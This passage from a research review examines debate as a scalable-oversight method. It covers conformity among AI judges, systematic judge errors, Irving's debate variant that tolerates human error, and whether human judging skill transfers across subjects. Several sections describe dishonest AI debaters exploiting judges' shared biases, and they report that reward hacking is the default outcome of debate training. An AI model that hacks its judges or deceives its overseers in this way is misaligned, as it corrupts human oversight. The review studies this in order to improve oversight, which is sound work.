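Carro and colleagues ran similar discussions among AI judges and found strong pressure to conform. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge that disagreed with the majority changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, the rates were 54% and 5%, and accuracy fell. Discussion significantly improved accuracy only in panels of seven judges with different models and different demographic descriptions in their prompts. These results are a reason to collect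 votes before people talk, but panels of people may behave differently.

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that juries could protect debate from debaters that exploit judges' predictable mistakes. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper favours diverse juries, because adding jurors who share a bias does not remove it. It leaves open how to use jurors' confidence, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether to mix people with AI judges. Voudouris and colleagues also want juries to withstand the worst claims a dishonest debater could choose. The human experiment did not test this, because the researchers assigned the statements debaters had to defend.

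### Mistakes that judges share

Voting removes mistakes that different judges make on different questions. It cannot remove a systematic error, which most judges make on the same question.

In two invented sets of questions, judges are right 65% of the time on average. In the first set, each judge has a 65% chance of being right on every question. In the second, each judge has a 75% chance on four-fifths of the questions. The other fifth involve a misleading argument that fools most people, and each judge has a 25% chance on these. This table shows what happens when five judges vote and accept a verdict only if enough of them agree.

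| Agreement required | First set: decided | First set: correct | Second set: decided | Second set: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three judges | 100% | 76% | 100% | 74% |
| At least four judges | 48% | 89% | 65% | 79% |
| All five judges | 12% | 96% | 24% | 80% |

The "correct" columns include only questions the judges decided. In the first set, requiring all five judges to agree makes the verdicts very reliable but leaves most questions undecided. In the second set, accuracy reaches only 80%, and adding more judges could not raise it further. A misleading argument produces just as much agreement as a good one, so agreement does not help tell them apart.

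Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* argues that if somebody can force a court's judges to agree, unanimity becomes a sign that they have done so, and the best defence is a rule against convicting on a unanimous vote. A debater that exploits a weakness the judges share could also produce unanimous verdicts. But debates with obvious answers could produce them too, so a rule against accepting unanimous verdicts would also throw out many of the safest ones.

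UK AISI lists systematic human error as a major problem for debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which used AI judges, describes judge hacking as the default outcome of training current models through debate, unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

### A debate that allows for human error

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) suggests changing the debate so that it gives the right result even if people are systematically wrong about some things. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper reports no test with human judges.

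He treats the human as a source of noisy answers. For each question x, the human gives each possible answer with some probability, because a person may not always answer the same question in the same way. In symbols, this is

H : X → ΔY,

where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers.

In this theory, debate is a shortcut for a long procedure of breaking a large question into small ones, having the human answer the smallest ones, and combining the answers.

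The procedure can handle random errors by asking the human the same question several times. This does not work for systematic errors, because the human keeps giving the same wrong answer. The procedure would have to find other questions that avoid the error, which Irving considers a demanding requirement. He instead proposes assuming that the human is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, weighted by how likely each question is to come up (the distribution μ), without anyone having to know which questions those are.

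In his altered debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may replace some of the human's answers with his own. He first has to choose a rule R that marks the questions whose answers he can replace, and the rule may mark only a fraction ε of them:

Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, with x drawn from μ.

If the assumption about human error is correct, Bob's allowance lets him replace the human's answer to every question the human gets wrong, so an honest Bob can correct any mistakes that Alice relies on to defend a false claim. A dishonest Bob can also use the allowance to replace correct answers. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any set of replacements within Bob's allowance.

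For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace ten answers. If Alice's argument is a chain of five steps, Bob can break it by replacing one answer. If her case needs only a majority of 25 separate pieces of evidence, each confirmed by one human answer, Bob can remove at most ten, so she still wins. Like prover-estimator debate, this procedure favours arguments that do not depend on every step being right.

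### Which questions count?

The choice of μ matters a great deal, because μ could describe the questions people normally face or those that trained debaters put to the judge. Irving warns that these may be very different. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions. Debaters trained to win might steer most debates towards that 1%, and the judge would then be wrong most of the time.

Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. For both kinds of questions, they would still be assuming that people are wrong on only a small fraction.

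Bob's rule also has to cover too many possible questions for him to write it out in full. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. To find out whether the rule marks a question, someone asks Cliff, who returns to the saved state before each question. This stops Bob from changing the rule to suit the debate. The developers also ask Cliff about a random sample of questions to check that he does not reject too many answers.

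This is a problem because Cliff must work out his decisions before the debate shows which questions matter. Building the rule up gradually might help, but questions in different parts of a debate can overlap, and Irving is not sure how to handle the overlap. He is also unsure what the method can guarantee when the debaters have limited computing power.

### Objections to the proposal

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked how anyone would choose ε. Experimenters can measure how often people are wrong only if they know the right answers, and debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

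Irving replied with two options. The first is to estimate the error rate using better answers, which a larger or more expert team with more time can sometimes find. This also requires knowing μ, which he admits is hard. The second is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, and then lower it slightly. He says this "isn't amazing". It would show how much protection developers can add while the system still makes useful progress, but people's actual error rate could still be higher.

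RogerDearnaley, another commenter, argued that a single error rate is too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and these mistakes may be mostly random, but a manipulator can push people's mistakes in a predictable direction. An error rate measured under calm conditions could therefore be too low for a debate with a skilled dishonest debater.

Dai also asked which questions have arguments that still work after Bob's replacements, and gave an example that suggests there may be few. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular computer program will ever stop running, and the human is replaced by a source that always gives the correct answer for any program. Only a tiny fraction of the source's answers bear on this program, so Bob can replace all the relevant ones. Alice then loses even when she is right, unless she can prove her claim without the source.

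The example assumes that Bob chooses his rule after seeing the main question, as he does in the version with Cliff. Irving's reply covers only the choice of ε. If many practical questions are like this one, the altered debate would still protect against accepting false claims but would also reject many true ones.

UK AISI recommends testing oversight methods with people as the debaters where AI models are not yet capable enough. Such a test could show how often honest debaters lose despite making correct arguments under rules like these.

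## Does skill at judging carry over to unfamiliar subjects?

It is not yet clear whether someone who judges debates well on one subject will judge them well on another. No experiment appears to have trained human judges on some subjects and then tested them on others. The closest evidence is that practice at stating probabilities has made people's confidence match their accuracy better on some new tasks but not on others.

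This question matters because researchers have to train and select judges on questions with known answers, where they can check the verdicts, but they want to use debate for questions that nobody has settled. A judge who is right in 90% of debates about short stories might do as well in debates about drug safety, or might be right in only 60% of them, and if the drug is new, it could take years to find out.

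A drop in accuracy could also do more harm than its size suggests. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate makes strong judges more accurate, because they can follow arguments they would not have thought of, while weak judges reward debaters for playing to their biases. Debate would then work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition, but if they are right, the same person could be above the threshold for stories and below it for medicine. Training AI models on that person's verdicts would then reward honesty on one subject and deception on the other.

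Three different things might carry over from one debate to another:

- Skill at weighing arguments would lead to more correct verdicts on the new subject.
- Calibration would make the judge's confidence fit better, even if the judge was right no more often than before.
- A changed belief would help only with related questions. A judge who learns from a debate that supersonic airliners once carried passengers can answer other questions about them, but has not become any better at judging debates about vaccines.

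### Judges who were good at one task

In the study by Michael and colleagues, every judge in the better half was right in at least 90% of debates between people. All those debates were about stories, so the results do not show how the same judges would do on other subjects. The 19 participants also judged human consultants and GPT-4 on the same kind of question, which allows a narrower comparison of how well they judged each.

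Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these verdicts. In the model, the log-odds that judge j is right in condition s (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) are

β₀ + β_s + u_j + u_js.

The first two terms give the average for the condition, u_j is the judge's general skill, and u_js is any extra strength or weakness the judge has in that condition. The model's published variances roughly indicate how far skill carried over between conditions.

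In the next table, the "stronger" judge is one standard deviation above average in skill and the "weaker" judge is one below. The last column shows how closely skill in each condition matched skill in debates between people, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Who argued | Procedure | Stronger judge | Weaker judge | Correlation with skill in human debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
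| People | Debate | 90% | 79% | – |
| People | Consultancy | 86% | 60% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 90% | 60% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 97% | 52% | 0.3 |

If these estimates are right, a judge's skill in debates between people predicted little about how well they could question a GPT-4 consultant, even on the same kind of question. But the sample was small, Michael and colleagues give no margins of error for the variances, and the model assumes that skill in human debates is entirely general. The figures are a reason to doubt that judging is a single skill, but they are too rough to support a stronger conclusion.

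Advice that participants exchanged in feedback sessions suggests why skill might not carry over. Judges found it useful to ask GPT-4 to summarise the whole story, because it sometimes revealed the correct answer while arguing for the incorrect one. This trick depends on a flaw in one model. With human consultants, judges learned to ask for long quotations from the beginning and end of the story, which is useful only when there is a text to quote. Other advice could apply to almost any subject. Judges described a version of events in which the other answer was true and challenged the consultant to disprove it, and they warned each other not to believe a consultant just for being responsive.

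Researchers at New York University came closer to testing a new subject. They asked five people who had judged for Khan and colleagues, and who had no programming experience, to predict the output of short computer programs. They ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies. On easy questions, the AI models argued so badly for wrong answers that even a single consultant rarely misled the judges. On harder questions, the models made too many mistakes on both sides. The researchers therefore dropped the project.

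These pilots provide almost no evidence about whether judging skill carries over to unfamiliar subjects. Nobody without judging experience answered the same questions, so good results could have come from easy questions instead of experience. The samples were also tiny. If judges had been right in nine of ten debates, their true accuracy could still have been between about 56% and almost 100%.

### Can judges recognise manipulative rhetoric?

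If judging is a general skill, someone who can recognise manipulative rhetoric on one subject should be able to recognise it on others. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, such rhetoric moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it.

Judges who recognised the rhetoric seemed to resist it better. Of the participants who read a manipulated debate, 88 (30%) correctly identified the side that used the rhetoric. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. This ability could plausibly carry over to unfamiliar subjects, because noticing that a debater is padding an argument or using jargon to impress takes little knowledge of the subject. But the difference does not show that spotting the rhetoric improved anyone's decision, because participants were asked about it after giving their verdicts, and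 someone who has just rejected one side may be more inclined to call it biased.

### What one debate taught judges about related questions

Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate affects answers to a related question that nobody debated. Their 89 judges first answered one question, for example about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, and read a debate about it. They then answered a different question about the same technology, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If the debate had convinced a judge that supersonic airliners existed, the second question should have been easier.

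Judges were right 50.6% of the time on the first question and 58.4% of the time on the related one. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from 49% to 67%, so it is not significantly above chance. Carro and colleagues give a p-value of 1.0 after correcting for multiple tests. Without the correction it would be about 0.14, which is still weak evidence that judges beat chance.

The results nevertheless suggest that debate's benefit carried over, because judges did about as well on related questions as judges in the main experiment did on the questions they had read about (57.6%). But the interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to +13 points, so the benefit could have been much smaller on related questions. The related questions may also have been easier or harder than the debated ones. No group answered them without reading a debate, so their difficulty wasn't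 measured.

The results look different when judges are separated by the general belief they started with.

| Initial general belief | Judges | First question | Related question |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 41 | 73.2% | 70.7% |
| False | 48 | 31.3% | 47.9% |

All the improvement came from judges who started with a false belief, and they finished at about the accuracy expected from guessing. The debate may have made them doubt their old belief without convincing them of the true one. If they had fully accepted the true position, they would probably have done about as well as the other judges, but a gap of 23 points remained, down from 42.

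Debaters had to argue from a general position, which may also have made this kind of learning unusually easy, because a judge could learn that position along with the answer. Without that rule, a debater could argue only about aviation policy, and the judge might learn nothing about an accident thirty years later.

Judges seemed cautious about applying what they had read. Their average confidence was only four points higher on the related question than on the first one, while judges in the main experiment became ten points more confident after reading a debate on the same question. But each person judged only one debate, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone became better at judging.

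### Does calibration training carry over?

Training in a particular field can improve people's calibration in that field. But *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* points out that designing a separate programme for every field is laborious, and that general training would be more efficient if people could apply it to their own work. Such transfer matters even more for debate, because nobody can design a programme with feedback for questions that have no known answers.

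*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) is the classic study. Participants answered general-knowledge questions and stated how likely each answer was to be right. In the first experiment, they did this 200 times in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after every session. They improved a great deal, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions gave the same pattern. The two experiments together trained only 24 people.

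Useful calibration training for debate judges may take only a session or two. But the extra sessions did not noticeably help the learning carry over to other subjects, so a judge who practises on thousands of stories may be no better prepared to judge debates about medicine than one who practises on a few hundred.

Calibration may fail to carry over partly because people can improve their scores with a simple correction. For example, a judge might always report 85% confidence but be right 70% of the time on the practice subject. After feedback, the judge subtracts 15 points from every report.

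| Subject | Accuracy | Confidence after training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice subject | 70% | 70% | Well calibrated |
| Easier subject | 85% | 70% | Underconfident by 15 points |
| Harder subject | 55% | 70% | Overconfident by 15 points |

The correction works fully only on subjects of similar difficulty. It still helps on the harder subject, where the judge would otherwise have been overconfident by 30 points, but it makes the judge underconfident on the easier one. To stay calibrated across subjects, the judge has to notice how hard each debate is, and nobody can check whether the judge has done so on questions without known answers.

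More recent evidence suggests that short, general training can help. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the training took less than half an hour, and it modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. The training was not specific to football, so the benefit seems to have carried over to a new subject. However, the study was exploratory and relied on statistically matching similar participants, which gives weaker evidence than a fully randomised trial.

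These students also found out the result of each football game within days, so they could keep learning from their mistakes. Experienced weather forecasters, who are among the best-calibrated people psychologists have studied, get the same kind of prompt feedback, but judges of unsettled questions would not.

Judges can also become better calibrated without reaching better verdicts. In one experiment, some participants received feedback on their performance and others were taught about the subject they were judging. Feedback reduced overconfidence but did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Teaching them about the subject improved that ability but made them more overconfident. If debate judges respond similarly, developers would need to train both calibration and the ability to recognize correct answers, and a short course on an unfamiliar subject could increase confident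 mistakes.

### Forecasters and problem solvers

Forecasting tournaments provide some of the best evidence that skill at judgment can last. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock ran several in the 2010s, asking thousands of volunteers to estimate the probability of political and economic events. A short course in probabilistic reasoning made forecasts modestly more accurate. The best forecasters in one year also tended to do well in the next, more often than luck alone would produce, even though the questions had changed and covered many countries and topics.

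However, forecasters with excellent records on politics have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI models would improve on benchmarks. Their skill may not have carried over, or it may only be that AI progress surprised nearly everyone. Forecasters can also look up information and revise their estimates for months, with no skilled opponent trying to mislead them, whereas a debate judge has to decide from what two debaters choose to say.

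Research on problem solving gives another reason for caution. People who learn to solve one problem often fail to apply the method to another with the same structure because it looks different and they don't recognise the similarity, especially when the problems come from different subjects. Seeing several examples can help them notice what the problems have in common. A 1958 calibration experiment that trained people on several different tasks also found moderate carry-over.

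Teachers of critical thinking often face the same difficulty. A student who can spot a missing control group in a psychology exercise may not notice one in a debate about teaching methods. Developers who want judges whose skill carries over should probably spread the training debates across many subjects rather than concentrate them in one.

### General skill or subject knowledge?

Much of the skill of judging plausibly carries over from one topic to another. A judge can notice when a debater changes the subject, list the points an opponent has not answered, and check that a quotation supports the claim attached to it. All three would have helped in the story debates, where judges often overlooked a clear argument or stopped before the debaters had replied to each other. A general skill would also help explain why, in the experiment by Salerno and colleagues, people who enjoy demanding thought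 sided with the stronger research more often.

These habits can fail when the judge does not understand the subject. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a drug cures back pain. The honest debater objects that the main study had no control group. The dishonest debater replies that each patient was their own control, because the researchers measured their pain before and after treatment. A judge who only tracks unanswered points will count the objection as answered, but one who knows that back pain often improves without treatment will see that the reply does not answer it.

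The mock jurors who remembered the flaws in a study without seeing why they mattered had a similar problem. They lacked knowledge of research methods, so more careful reading would not have helped them much. This knowledge applies to many subjects, so teaching it might help people judge debates about medicine, psychology and education, but it would help little in a debate over a mathematical proof.

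A good rule for judging may apply only to some subjects. In the study by Liu and colleagues, participants who focused on physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The researchers suggest directing judges' attention to such evidence. That might work for detective stories, but a debate about economic policy has no physical evidence, and the judge would have to know what to look for instead. The experiment also used only four stories, so participants may have mentioned physical evidence more often in the easiest ones.

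General skill at judging and knowledge of the subject probably both matter, in proportions that vary with the subject. Careful reading may be enough when debaters can quote a text that both sides accept, but judges have a harder time doing without subject knowledge when the debaters disagree about what the evidence implies.

### A test on held-out subjects

Researchers could measure how much judging skill carries over by training judges on some subjects and testing them on others. They might train people on debates about stories, medical claims and history, then test them on debates about computer programs, economics and logic puzzles. Independent experts would need to check the answers to all the questions.

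The researchers would randomly assign non-experts to a trained or an untrained group. Trained judges would decide practice debates, state how confident they are in each decision, and then learn the correct answer. A third group could read the same debates without learning the answers, to show whether judges need feedback or only familiarity with debates. Everyone would then judge the same new debates on subjects left out of the practice, as would experts in each of those subjects.

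| Result on held-out subjects | If judging is mostly a general skill | If judging depends mostly on subject knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and untrained non-experts | Trained judges clearly more accurate | Little difference |
| Subject experts and trained non-experts | Small difference | Experts clearly more accurate |
| One person's accuracy on different subjects | Strongly related | Weakly related |

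Training might also improve judges' calibration but not their accuracy, so the researchers should score the credences as well as the verdicts. Experts may already know some answers, so everyone should also give a credence before the debate starts. Having non-experts answer some questions without a debate would also help, because training might improve their guesses instead of their use of arguments.

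For the results to be meaningful, the researchers should rotate which subjects they hold out, because high accuracy on an easy subject could be mistaken for successful transfer. They should also withhold the correct answers during the final test so that judges don't learn the new subject from them. Michael and colleagues warn that judges grow more familiar with a topic as they judge more debates on it, so each person can judge only a limited number of debates on each held-out subject before they are no longer clearly a non-expert.

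The final test should also use debaters that the judges have not met in training. Otherwise, judges could do well by recognising one model's habits, as they did when they asked GPT-4 to summarise the story. Some of the dishonest debaters should use tactics missing from the practice debates, since training a model to win would favour those tactics.

A convincing test would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 70% to 80%, researchers would need about 290 independent judgments in each group. For an improvement from 70% to 75%, they would need about 1,250. Several judgments by the same person are not fully independent, so the real numbers would be higher. For comparison, Michael and colleagues collected 154 debates between people in about six months.

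Testing whether the same people judge well on different subjects is harder still. Suppose judges differ in true accuracy by as much as Michael and colleagues' model implies for human debates, and skill carries over perfectly. If each person judged 20 debates per subject, chance would lower the correlation between their scores on two subjects to about 0.3. With 100 debates per subject, it would be about 0.7. Researchers running a small study could easily find a weak correlation and wrongly conclude that skill does not carry over.

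### Questions that nobody can answer

Even a large and successful test would use questions that people have already settled. The honest debater can usually cite the evidence that settled them, and the judge only has to recognise it. On an open question, that evidence may not exist yet, or it may take a form the judge has never seen. If the debaters understand the subject better than anyone, there may also be no subject experts to compare the judge with.

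Researchers could get some evidence about whether to trust trained judges on questions that no expert can answer by grading the held-out questions by difficulty. If the judges were right 85% of the time on questions that most experts can answer but only 65% of the time on those that few can, it would be unwise to trust them on questions that no expert can. If their accuracy stayed at 85% throughout, that would be encouraging, but it could still fall on questions harder than any in the test, for instance because more capable debaters had found arguments whose flaws no judge could spot.

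Another option is to hold debates about questions that will soon be answered, such as the result of an unfinished experiment. Neither the debaters nor the researchers could know the answer in advance. This makes the task more realistic but also changes it, because a debater arguing for the correct answer may not know that it is correct. These questions also still have answers that people can check within a few years. If nobody can check a claim, a judge's 90% confidence in it can't be compared with an outcome, however well calibrated that judge has been on other questions.
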